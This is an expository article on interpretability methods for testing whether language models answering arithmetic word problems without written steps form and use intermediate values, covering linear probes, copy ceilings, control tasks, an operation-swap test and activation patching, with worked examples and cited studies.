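# When a decodable intermediate value is one the model uses: testing language models that answer math problems without written steps

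## What it means for a model to hold a value and to use it

Large language models can often answer an arithmetic word problem without writing out any steps. Suppose a model is asked, "Maya has 12 stickers, gets 9 more and uses 4. How many are left?" If it replies only "17", it has given a direct answer. A person working in the obvious order would first calculate 21, the number of stickers Maya had before using any. The number 21 is an intermediate value, which means that the step-by-step solution needs it but it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Does the model ever form this value? If something inside the model does correspond to 21, did the model use it to get 17?

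Showing that a model holds a value does not show that the model uses it, though researchers often write as if it did. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe drawing causal conclusions from correlational evidence as a recurring pattern in work on model internals. The sticker problem is based on one from *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, in which Shalev Merin (2026) tested a small language model on sets of 7,200 problems whose answers all had the form a + b − c.

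### States, probes and interventions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many models, single digits. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position twice. Its attention module brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms what has collected at that position. With the normalisation steps left out, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes layer ℓ as

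h′ = hℓ₋₁ + Attn(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is a state. A 40-token problem in a 28-layer model produces 1,120 states, any of which might hold the 21. Because layers add to the stream, a quantity that an early layer wrote can remain in later states long after the last component that uses it has run.

To find out what a state contains, researchers fit a probe. A linear probe predicts a quantity as W·h + b, where h is the state, and W and b come from fitting to problems whose correct values the researcher knows. For the stickers, one would collect the state at the last token of several thousand problems, label each with its own a + b, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. If it predicts well on problems outside its training set, a + b is decodable at that position and layer. (Whether the probe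 has found a sum, or only copies of the 12 and the 9 from which it can work out the sum itself, is a separate matter.)

An intervention changes a model's internal state partway through a run and lets the rest of the model continue from there. Suppose an edit makes the model represent 30 where it had represented 21. If the model gets its answer by subtracting 4 from that number, it should now answer 26. This is the counterfactual answer, which follows from the changed value and the problem's other numbers. A value counts as used when changing it inside the model changes the answer to the counterfactual one. It is inert at a given position and layer when a probe can read it there but changing it there has no effect on the answer.

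The definition requires a particular new answer because almost any large enough edit will change the output somehow. If the model replies 3 or produces unrelated text after the edit, the edit has probably damaged it, and the reply is no evidence that 21 was a step on the way to 17. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a probe estimates an association, while an intervention estimates what happens to the output when someone sets the state by hand. A successful probe therefore supports the claim that a quantity is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

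### A network whose output never receives the sum

The difference is easiest to see in a network small enough to work by hand. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built one that adds three numbers i, j and k. It has three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = i + j

h₂ = i + j + k

h₃ = k

output = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first unit equals the sum of the first two inputs on every problem, so reading that sum requires no trained probe. A natural hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately, and then combines them. All the observed values fit this hypothesis, since h₁ + h₃ equals the output on every problem, as 5 + 4 = 9 does here. The first unit also correlates with the output, at about 0.82 if the inputs are independent random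 digits, because both depend on the first two inputs.

If we set the first unit to 11, the hypothesis predicts an output of 11 + 4 = 15. The output stays at 9 because the weight from that unit to the output is zero. The output depends only on the second unit, which holds the finished total. So i + j is perfectly decodable from the first unit, but its value there has no effect on the output.

The same network shows why the exact counterfactual answer matters. A probe on all three units can recover i + j equally well from h₁ or from h₂ − h₃, and the fit with the smallest weights is a blend, ⅔h₁ + ⅓h₂ − ⅓h₃. Moving the hidden units along that direction until the probe's reading rises from 5 to 11 changes them to 11, 12 and 1. The output becomes 12 because the edit also changes h₂, the unit that carries the total. If the network used i + j, the output would be 15, so someone who counted any change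 as success would wrongly report that it does.

Geiger and colleagues chose this network's weights to make the point, rather than training it. Training can produce something similar. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a trained transformer and found that the intermediate values that could be read from it did not travel along the route to the output that they tested.

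### Used where, and on which problems

A transformer has many states, so "the model uses 21" is shorthand. An experiment shows only that the model uses the value at certain positions, after certain layers, on a certain set of problems.

The same value can be present at several token positions, and the model may use it at only some of them. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B name the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without writing the country itself. The model used the country at the city's token, but at the prompt's last token the country could be decoded and had no effect on the answer.

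Whether editing a value changes the answer can depend on the layer. Suppose that attention in layer 15 copies the 21 from the word "more" to the last position of the sticker problem. An edit to the state at "more" after layer 10 will affect the answer. The same edit after layer 20 will not if no later layer attends to that word, although a probe may read 21 there as clearly as before. The later state is then inert, even though the model used the 21 from that position earlier.

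A model that forms 21 on the way to solving 12 + 9 − 4 might not form it for 12 + 9 − 9, where the last two numbers cancel. It could also solve the first problem without forming 21, by computing 9 − 4 = 5 and then 12 + 5 = 17. Experiments often cover a narrow range of problems. For example, one set of Shalev Merin's direct-answer tests uses only single-digit values, with first sums no larger than 7, in problems that the model had answered correctly. Restricting the tests to correct answers is sensible, since there is little point in looking for the steps behind a wrong answer, but results from such problems provide little evidence about harder ones.

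### Being able to use a value, needing it, and ordinarily computing from it

Even with the place and the problems fixed, "the model uses 21" can mean three things. It may mean that the model will compute from a 21 that someone supplies (sufficiency), that it cannot get the answer without the 21 (necessity), or that it computes from the 21 when nobody interferes (ordinary use).

Researchers test for sufficiency and necessity by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that inserting activity from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Doing the reverse tests whether the activity being replaced was necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. In the guide's example, which involves the words "Nobel" and "Peace",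 the second test identifies both word embeddings, an attention head and a neuron as necessary, but only the neuron restores the behaviour by itself.

The opposite mismatch comes from redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a component can be sufficient to flip a decision when no single component is necessary for it. In a made-up example, three components each add −1 to a score whose sign decides the answer, and each would add +4 on some other problem. Replacing one component with its counterpart from the other problem changes the score from −3 to +2, which flips the answer. Deleting one instead changes the score to −2, so the answer stays the same. The effect of insertion depends on how much a component differs between the two problems, while the effect of deletion depends on how much it contributes to this one, and neither quantity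 determines the other. Similarly, a model with three copies of the 21 could still answer 17 after any one of them is deleted.

People usually want to know about ordinary use, which is harder to establish. Another three-unit network, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), illustrates the difficulty. The network copies its input x to its output. Its hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (connected, but always at zero), and the third copies x to the output.

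With an input of 3, the units hold 3, 0 and 3. If we replace only the part of this state that lies along the diagonal between the first two units with the corresponding part from a run with input 7, the units become 5, 2 and 3. The output is then 2·2 + 3 = 7, the counterfactual answer, even though the working unit still holds 3. The edit took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and passed it through the second, which is zero in every ordinary run.

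It is debatable how much this example shows. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in a network this simple, because rotating the hidden layer's axes turns the suspect direction into the working one and the others into a disconnected and a dormant direction. They argue that the labels mean more in a real transformer, where the directions belong to different components. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway reading of one of Makelov and colleagues' real cases. I think the general caution still applies to arithmetic, at least as a matter of logic, because an edit that produces the right counterfactual answer shows only that the model can reach that answer from the edited state, and the model may never enter that state by itself.

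The definition of "used" given earlier tests only for sufficiency, so it is weaker than the everyday word, and ordinary use has to be inferred from it. That inference is safer when the inserted state is one the model itself produced on another problem, and when the effect is no larger than the effect of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state replacement as their reference because it involves no learned choice of direction.

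### What a correct direct answer leaves open

Evaluators usually see only the answer, 17. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can agree on every test input and still compute in radically different ways, one using a method that generalises and the other a brittle shortcut. In short arithmetic problems, a model could plausibly reach the answer without working step by step.

A model could look up a memorised answer instead of calculating it. There are only 1,000 ways to fill a problem with three single digits, few enough for a model to have memorised the answers. Shalev Merin allows for this possibility in Qwen2.5-7B, which uses the given numbers so late that a memorised table would fit the results as well as a calculation.

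A model may also use rules of thumb or parallel routes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarises two earlier accounts. In one, language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over a sparse set of neurons. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate pathways for the rough size of a result and for its units digit. A model that handled the sticker problem in the second way might find by one route that the answer is between 13 and 22 and by the other that it ends in 7, which leaves only 17. Such a model would have formed at most the last digit of 21.

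A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to intermediate steps. Ouro-1.4B is a looped model, which runs the same layers several times before it answers. One hope for such models is that the extra loops let them work through intermediate steps without writing them down. Ouro-1.4B's direct-answer accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rises from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. But Shalev Merin found that almost all of the gain comes with the second loop, which also improves results on benchmarks without arithmetic.

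Knowing how a model reaches its answers matters in practice when the problems change. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to give direct answers to chains of additions and subtractions. When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model worked through them one at a time internally. It solved every test problem of up to five steps, the longest it had trained on, and got 99% right at six steps and nearly 90% at seven. When the order varied, the model learned to combine the numbers directly instead of working through the steps. That works only if the problem never subtracts an intermediate result, and Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in the leading language models of the time.

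The sticker problem would not expose a model that just strings the numbers together, because the intermediate value, 21, is never subtracted from anything. Both that shortcut and careful working give 12 + 9 − 4 = 17. Suppose instead that Maya needs 30 stickers, has 12 and gets 9 more, and the question is how many she still needs. The correct answer is 30 − (12 + 9) = 9, but a model that strung the numbers together would compute 30 − 12 + 9 and answer 27.

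## Checking what a probe for an intermediate value is reading

A probe that gets 21 from a model's states on the sticker problem may be reading a sum the model worked out. It may instead be reading copies of the 12 and the 9, a mixture of the two, or the answer 17 together with the 4. Researchers can test most of these possibilities before altering anything inside the model, by choosing the problems carefully and fitting a few extra probes for comparison.

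### Training and scoring the probe

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used a fairly standard procedure. Their problems are short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, in which every value is a single digit. They fitted a separate linear probe for each combination of position, layer and variable. Each probe turns the model's state at that position and layer into ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 new ones. If the probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate at some position, they took the model to have computed the variable's value by that position.

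A probe's score means little unless we know how the test problems differ from the training problems. Kudo and colleagues left every calculation used in training, such as 1 + 2, out of the test problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 1 and 2 go with 3. Shalev Merin instead tested each probe on sentence templates it had not been trained on.

The probe's score should also be compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer. For a last digit, that baseline can be well above 10%, because numbers in word problems do not end in every digit equally often. Shalev Merin trained a probe to read the last digit of the largest number in each question, and it got 40.8% right, exactly the same score as always guessing the most common digit.

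The logit lens is a quick first check that needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to a state from partway through the network. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) uses it to look for the unwritten product 9 when the model is given the prompt "2 + 3 * 3 =". If 9 is among the ten highest-ranked tokens, the state probably contains the product. If it is not, the state may still hold the 9 in a form that the output layer does not pick up, which is why a probe is also useful.

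### A digit that is present but hard to read

A probe for 21 is easier to interpret once we know how well a probe does on something simpler, such as a digit in the question. Shalev Merin tested this at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

The test uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Shalev Merin took 77 word problems, picked one or two multi-digit numbers in each, and made ten copies of the prompt for each number, changing only its last digit. Any difference between the last-token states of two copies must come from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes what the copies share, and a probe can then train on what is left. Shalev Merin also trained an ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, with no average to subtract. The table gives the accuracy of both probes; guessing would score 0.10.

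| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe, small training set | Best ordinary probe, large training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

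The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. At the model's other layers, the ordinary probe reached at most 0.29 when trained on 45,000 questions. More data might help a little, but on GSM8K questions the last doubling of the training set added less than 0.01.

The digit is hard to read because it changes the state very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among ten copies of a question is only 5–7% of the spread among different questions, and the questions differ strongly along the same directions as the digit, so an ordinary probe has to find a small signal within that variation. When the prompts differ only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?", the ordinary probe scores 0.96–1.00 on both numbers.

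A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, at least when the wording varies. It is still unknown how weak the evidence is for a computed value, such as 21. Shalev Merin compared the two probes on a computed value only in small transformers trained on problems with fixed wording, where the ordinary probe did about as well as the minimal-pair probe. The minimal-pair probe also can't replace the ordinary one in everyday use, because it can read a new prompt only by comparing it with other versions of the same prompt.

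The same experiments also make successful probes harder to interpret. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the problems, such as "a nearby park has 43 benches", and varied its number. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe scored 0.96–1.00 when reading the changed digit at the last token, and 0.99–1.00 when reading a colour word in the same sentence. Changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of cases, so the probe was probably not picking up a change in the answer. A model's last-token state seems to carry a trace of more or less everything in the question, including both numbers from which a probe could calculate a sum.

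### What a probe can get from copies alone

Suppose the last-token state contains copies of the 12 and the 9 but not their sum. If one direction in the state tracks a and another tracks b, a linear probe can get 21 by adding the two readings itself. It will be right every time, even on pairs of numbers it never trained on, so keeping the training and test arithmetic separate, as Kudo and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this.

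A probe can predict much of an intermediate value from copies of the inputs, even when the value is not their sum. If a and b are independent random digits, a weighted sum of the two accounts for about 83% of the variance in their product. A regression probe with an R² of 0.83 for a·b may therefore be reading only copies of a and b, even if the model never multiplied them.

To see exactly how much copies can provide, write the state as h = f(a) + g(b), where f(a) is whatever vector the model stores for a and g(b) is whatever it stores for b. A one-hot code represents a digit as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that digit's place and 0 everywhere else. Let F be the matrix whose columns are f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(9). Multiplying F by the one-hot code of a picks out the column f(a), and a matrix G does the same for b. A linear probe with weights W and constant v then computes

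W·h + v = (W·F)·onehot(a) + (W·G)·onehot(b) + v

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the one-hot codes. So whatever a linear probe can get from copies of the digits, however the model encodes them, a linear probe can also get from the one-hot codes alone. Shalev Merin calls the accuracy of the probe on the one-hot codes the copy ceiling. If a probe on the model's states is more accurate than this ceiling, the states must contain something that combines a and b.

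Whether a probe can beat the ceiling depends on the label. For the sum as a quantity, copies of a and b already give a perfect score, so the comparison is useless. The sum's last digit works much better. For any given a, the ten possible last digits of b produce each last digit of a + b exactly once, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict it, and neither does knowing b alone. Logistic regression on the one-hot codes therefore stays at chance. On plain additions, Shalev Merin's ceiling for the last digit was 0.10, while a probe on the states of Ouro-1.4B scored 0.71.

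The ceiling rises when the problems leave out some combinations of digits, so researchers need to compute it separately for each label and set of problems. The calculation should include all the numbers in the question, not just a and b. It should also include the carry from the units column if that carry determines the token the model is about to write.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives another argument that its probes were not just adding up copies of the operands. Probes doing that should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable. The operands were readable almost perfectly in early layers, but the correct result was readable only in deeper ones. This is good evidence that later layers computed something, though it does not show that they computed the sum, because some other mixture of the two operands could also take several layers to form.

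### Control tasks and conditional probing

The practice of checking a probe against an uninformed baseline comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on finds this information in the model's states or simply learns the task during training. They created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe can succeed at this task only by memorising the labels, since they follow no pattern.

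Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got almost all of its score on the real labels by memorising. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although their 71.2% on random labels shows that they can memorise a lot too.

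*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to direct answers. Its probes predict which states from a written solution will recover the answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the solution recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising where a state came from. To check for this, the study shuffles the real labels among states from the same position and trains a second probe on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

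*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks can be trivial and unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its new probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed the other way. The explanation the paper considers is that the states may contain enough information to reconstruct the labels, even though they are random. The same thing happens in arithmetic, where it caused one of Shalev Merin's tests to fail.

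A different difficulty arises when researchers subtract a baseline score from a probe's score. Imagine a state that has lost most of its copies of the 12 and the 9 but kept some trace of their sum. A probe on that state might do worse than a probe on the bare digits, and the subtraction would give a negative result even though the state has something that the digits lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the baseline to both probes:

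gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here Perf is a probe's performance, B is the baseline information, h is the state, and the semicolon means that the probe receives both inputs. The zero is a placeholder with no information. Because the probe already has B, the state only has to contribute what B leaves out. In RoBERTa, another language model, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the rest lasts much deeper into the network.

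Shalev Merin describes the copy ceiling as a conditional probe whose baseline is the inputs. But in practice the excess over the ceiling is the difference between the scores of two separately trained probes, so it can come out too low when a state holds poor copies of the inputs. A positive excess is therefore more informative than the absence of one.

### The answer with the last number added back

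In any problem of the form a + b − c, the sum a + b equals the answer plus c. If a model has already computed the answer, 17, and also represents c, 4, a probe can add them and read 21, even if the model reached 17 without computing 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, treat this kind of confusion as a problem of ownership. They study the geometric shapes, such as circles and helices, that numbers form in a model's states, and ask whether a shape belongs to the quantity the probe targets or to a related one that the model also represents.

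Including the answer and c in the copy ceiling accounts for states that merely store them side by side. It does not account for states where the model has added them together, which also gives 21. As Shalev Merin points out, no probe label can distinguish a sum that led to the answer from a sum that came from adding c back, because the two are the same number on every problem.

A better option is to read an earlier state. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so at the word "more" in the sticker problem, the model has not yet reached the 4. A sum that a probe reads there cannot come from the answer. However, the model may not combine any numbers until the end of the question, so finding no sum at that word is only weak evidence about what happens later.

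Shalev Merin also tried to determine the order of computation by tracking models during training. If a model computes the sum first and uses it to get the answer, the sum might become readable earlier in training. Across 18 small transformers trained on a ± b − c, signs of a first partial result never appeared before the answer did. Two of the three designs reached about 99% accuracy on two-digit problems without showing signs of such a result at any position. These findings are suggestive but weak evidence, because the checks used the accuracy-based test that later failed.

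### Mixtures and the operation swap

Beating the copy ceiling shows that a and b have been combined, but most ways of combining two numbers are not addition. Suppose that a and b are each 0 or 1, and that the state contains copies of both and their product, ab. A linear probe can then read the last binary digit of the sum perfectly, because it equals a + b − 2ab. The probe can just as easily read whether a is larger than b (a − ab) or whether at least one of them is 1 (a + b − ab), since every function of the two digits is a weighted sum of a, b, ab and a constant. A researcher who probes only for the last digit of the sum will conclude that the network adds, even though it computed a product.

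Neuroscientists call this phenomenon nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that a cell's response to two features together is not the sum of its responses to each. As *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* explains, such responses can support a wider range of readouts than responses without interactions. This flexibility may help a brain or a network, but it makes a successful probe harder to interpret.

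Shalev Merin found what looks like this kind of mixing in Ouro-1.4B. On a second set of additions, Shalev Merin probed for the difference as well as the sum. The result for a − b was 0.46 above its copy ceiling, while the result for a + b was only 0.37 above, even though the questions asked only for sums and answering them didn't require a difference. The 0.71 on plain additions therefore may not show that the model has formed the sum before it writes anything.

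The operation swap tests for this by changing which combination the problem needs. Each problem has two versions that differ only in the first step. In one, a friend gave Maya b more stickers, so the answer is a + b − c. In the other, the friend took b of her stickers, so the answer is a − b − c. If the model has computed the first step, a + b should stand out on the addition problems and a − b on the subtraction problems. If the probe is reading a generic mixture, neither should stand out, or the same one should stand out on both.

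Let S be some measure of how strongly a quantity shows up in the states. Then

D₊ = S(a + b) − S(a − b), on addition problems

D₋ = S(a − b) − S(a + b), on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋)/2

Averaging D₊ and D₋ removes any fixed preference for the sum or the difference. Suppose the sum scores 10 and the difference 4 on both kinds of problem. Then D₊ is 6, D₋ is −6 and I is 0, as it should be for a model that doesn't use the operation. If instead the sum scores 12 and the difference 5 on addition problems, and the sum scores 4 and the difference 10 on subtraction problems, then D₊ is 7, D₋ is 6 and I is 6.5.

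The swap doesn't show whether the model computed the needed combination before the answer or recovered it from the answer afterwards. On the subtraction problems, a − b is again the answer plus c, so the needed combination changes with the operation in both cases.

### Why comparing accuracies failed

In the first version of the swap, the measure S was probe accuracy above the copy ceiling. Shalev Merin tested this version with a positive control, a test whose correct result is known in advance. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step problems by writing the intermediate value b and then the answer a, as in "b = 5, a = 6". One token before it writes the 5, the model must have that value more or less ready, so a working test should detect it there.

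The operands were clearly combined, at 0.25 above the copy ceiling, but the value of I was only 0.017, well short of the required 0.05. To find out why, Shalev Merin probed the same states for random functions of the two operands, much like a control task. The probe read four of these functions at 0.99–1.00, about as well as it read the sum and the difference. The states identified each pair of operands so clearly that a probe could read off any label attached to the pair. Since all of these scores were close to 100%, the needed combination could not score much higher than the others.

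Accuracy has the same limitation in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which reports linear probes for 164 concepts in a language model at different stages of training. From the first trained checkpoint onwards, the median accuracy was at least 0.998, and about 145 of the concepts scored 0.99 or above. Scores this high cannot rank the concepts or show how they develop.

Besides missing a value that was almost certainly present, the accuracy-based swap could also give a false positive. Shalev Merin built synthetic states from copies, the answer and a generic mixture, without the first-step result, and some still produced an I of up to 0.14, nearly three times the required minimum.

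The replacement measures how much of the variation in the states each quantity explains. It works as follows:

1. Take families of problems in which a and b vary and everything else stays fixed, and subtract each family's average state.
2. Use regression to remove everything that copies of the inputs can explain, along with the answer where it could stand in for the intermediate value.
3. Group the remaining states by the value of a + b, average each group, and measure what share of the remaining variance these averages explain in families held out from the averaging.
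4. Do the same for a − b, and put the two shares into the formula for I.

This can work where accuracy fails. If a state stored an unrelated random vector for each of the 100 pairs of digits, a probe could read the last digit of the sum or the difference perfectly. Yet once the copies were removed, each of these last digits would explain only about a ninth of what remains, so D₊ and D₋ would both be close to zero. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, argue similarly for measuring variance in general. In one speech model, their probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. They argue that these scores don't establish which matters more to the model's states. They therefore reverse the probe, predicting the states from the features and measuring how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.

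Shalev Merin's new test compares I with N, the average share explained by the combination each problem needs (a + b for addition, a − b for subtraction). The states count as following the operation if I is at least 0.30 × N, its confidence interval is above zero, and both D₊ and D₋ are positive. They count as not following it if the interval's upper end is below 0.10 × N. Anything in between is unclear.

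The 0.30 figure comes from 420 sets of synthetic states that contained copies and a generic mixture but no computed value. The mixtures included products of random codes, products of periodic functions of the digits, and the output of a random network. The highest ratio of I to N in these sets was 0.19, which Shalev Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up. None of another 420 sets passed. Real models may mix numbers in ways that none of these mixtures imitate.

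After fixing the rule, Shalev Merin tested it on new positive controls. One token before the model wrote the value, the rule detected it in both Qwen2.5-7B (ratio 0.65) and Mistral-7B (0.48). Mistral-7B replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 78% of the problems, below the planned minimum of 80%. Shalev Merin made the substitution after seeing that result but did not change the test. This is reasonable support for the method, though it rests on two models and one type of problem. Three tokens before the value appeared, the result was unclear, and the difference was ahead on both kinds of problem. Shalev Merin therefore advises against treating an unclear result as absence when the model is still some way from writing the value.

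A probe can pass the swap even where the model does not use the value. Shalev Merin trained five small transformers on problems where they had to add or subtract two numbers, look up a result and combine it with a third number several tokens later. Interventions showed that the models used the unwritten intermediate value from a semicolon after the second number, and the swap detected the value there in all five. The swap also detected it at every other position tested, including filler tokens where the value had no effect on the answer. Most of these detections were correct, since a separate probe could read the value at the fillers with an accuracy of 0.90–1.00 in four of the models and about 0.64 in the fifth, far above its score for random functions of the same inputs. The swap gave one false positive in 270 sets of synthetic states.

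Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between what a probe identifies and what affects the output. In their tests of arithmetic in language models, shapes that belonged to the probed quantity changed the output about as often as shapes inherited from a related quantity.

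## Swapping whole internal states between two problems

A probe that passes the operation swap shows that a + b can be decoded from the model's states, but a researcher has to change the value to learn whether the model uses it. The simplest way, called activation patching, is to take a state that the model produced on one problem and insert it while the model is solving another. This requires no probe and no choice of direction. Every inserted state is one that the model really produces, although the model may never produce that combination of inserted and original states by itself.

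### The procedure

The recipient is the problem whose run the researcher alters, and the donor is the problem that supplies the states. (Many papers call the two runs "corrupted" and "clean".) The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the donor and store its states.
2. Run the model on the recipient without changing anything, and record the answer.
3. Run the recipient again. At the chosen layer and position, replace the state with the donor's state from the same layer and the matching position.
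4. Let the rest of the model run normally, and read the new answer.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of problems, and for every layer and position of interest.

The recipient problem's text and the model's weights stay the same. The recipient's other states still hold its own numbers, and later layers can combine these with what came from the donor, so a patch can produce an answer that belongs to neither problem.

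### Choosing the two problems

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the choice of the second prompt essentially defines what a patching experiment tests. Suppose the recipient is the sticker problem (12 + 9 − 4 = 17) and the donor differs only in its first number (14 + 9 − 4 = 19). If the patch changes the answer to 19, the model may have used the donor's intermediate value, 23, used a copy of the 14, or repeated the donor's answer, since any of these would produce 19.

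It is better to change all the numbers, so that different explanations predict different answers. With 15 + 8 − 10 = 13 as the donor, the predictions are:

| What the model takes from the donor | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 + 9 − 4 | 17 |
| The intermediate value | 23 − 4 | 19 |
| The final answer | 13 | 13 |
| The first number | 15 + 9 − 4 | 20 |
| The second number | 12 + 8 − 4 | 16 |
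| The third number | 12 + 9 − 10 | 11 |
| The first and second numbers together | 15 + 8 − 4 | 19 |

The counterfactual answer, 19, appears twice. This happens with any choice of numbers because the first two numbers always add up to the intermediate value.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, so the donor's 10 takes two tokens and the recipient's 4 only one. The positions after that number no longer line up, and the researcher has to match them by role, such as "the last token of the prompt". A donor of 15 + 8 − 9 = 14 avoids this problem and still gives a separate prediction for each single number. The answers 13, 16, 17 and 19 all begin with the same digit, so a test of only the first token the model writes could not distinguish them.

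The model should be able to solve both problems correctly without patching. Otherwise, a wrong answer that happens to equal 19 would count as a success, and the donor might never have contained 23.

### Choosing positions and layers

The word "more" in the sticker problem is a good position to patch because it comes before the last number, so the donor's state there cannot contain the donor's answer. Patching it only after layer 10 doesn't change the information that moved from "more" to later tokens in earlier layers. Replacing the state after every layer changes that information too, but then the experiment no longer shows in which layers it moved.

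Some patches work for uninteresting reasons. Before the first layer, inserting the donor's state at the token "9" is the same as changing the 9 in the question to 8, and any model that can solve the problem will then answer 16. After the last layer, inserting the donor's state at the last token makes the model write whatever it would have written next for the donor. The informative results lie between these extremes, so researchers usually try a range of layers and positions. Researchers who don't know where the value might be can also replace the states at every position between the numbers and the answer at once. With many combinations, one is likely to look good by chance, so it is safer to choose the best one on some pairs and measure its effect on others.

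The results can differ sharply between token positions. In Shalev Merin's test, the model had to name the capital of the country a given city is in. Replacing the state at the city's last token with one from a city in another country, after a single layer between 4 and 12, made the model name the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. The same swap at the prompt's last token had no effect through layer 20.

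### Counting answers or measuring probabilities

The hit rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives exactly the counterfactual answer. It is easy to interpret but misses effects too weak to change the answer, which is why many studies measure probabilities instead.

Suppose that a patch raises the probability of 19 from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers the probability of 17 from 0.90 to 0.80. The model still answers 17, so this is not a hit. One common measure is the change in log P(19) − log P(17), which here is +2.4. Another, from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, averages the relative changes in the two probabilities. Writing P for the probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, the effect is

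½ × [(P*(19) − P(19)) / P(19) + (P(17) − P*(17)) / P*(17)]

In the example, this is ½ × (9 + 0.125), or about 4.6. Almost all of it comes from the probability of 19, which rises tenfold but only to 1%.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped states between 15 pairs of problems with opposite carries. In every condition, the patches raised the probability of the counterfactual digit relative to the original one. But the counterfactual digit became the more likely of the two in only 42.2% of cases, and the model never produced the complete predicted answer. This is evidence that the states contain something related to the carry, but it doesn't establish that swapping them changes the carry the model uses.

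The probability of 19 could also rise because the patch has made the model less certain in general, so that every wrong number becomes more likely. Comparing 19 with a number that none of the explanations predicts, such as 18, would help rule this out.

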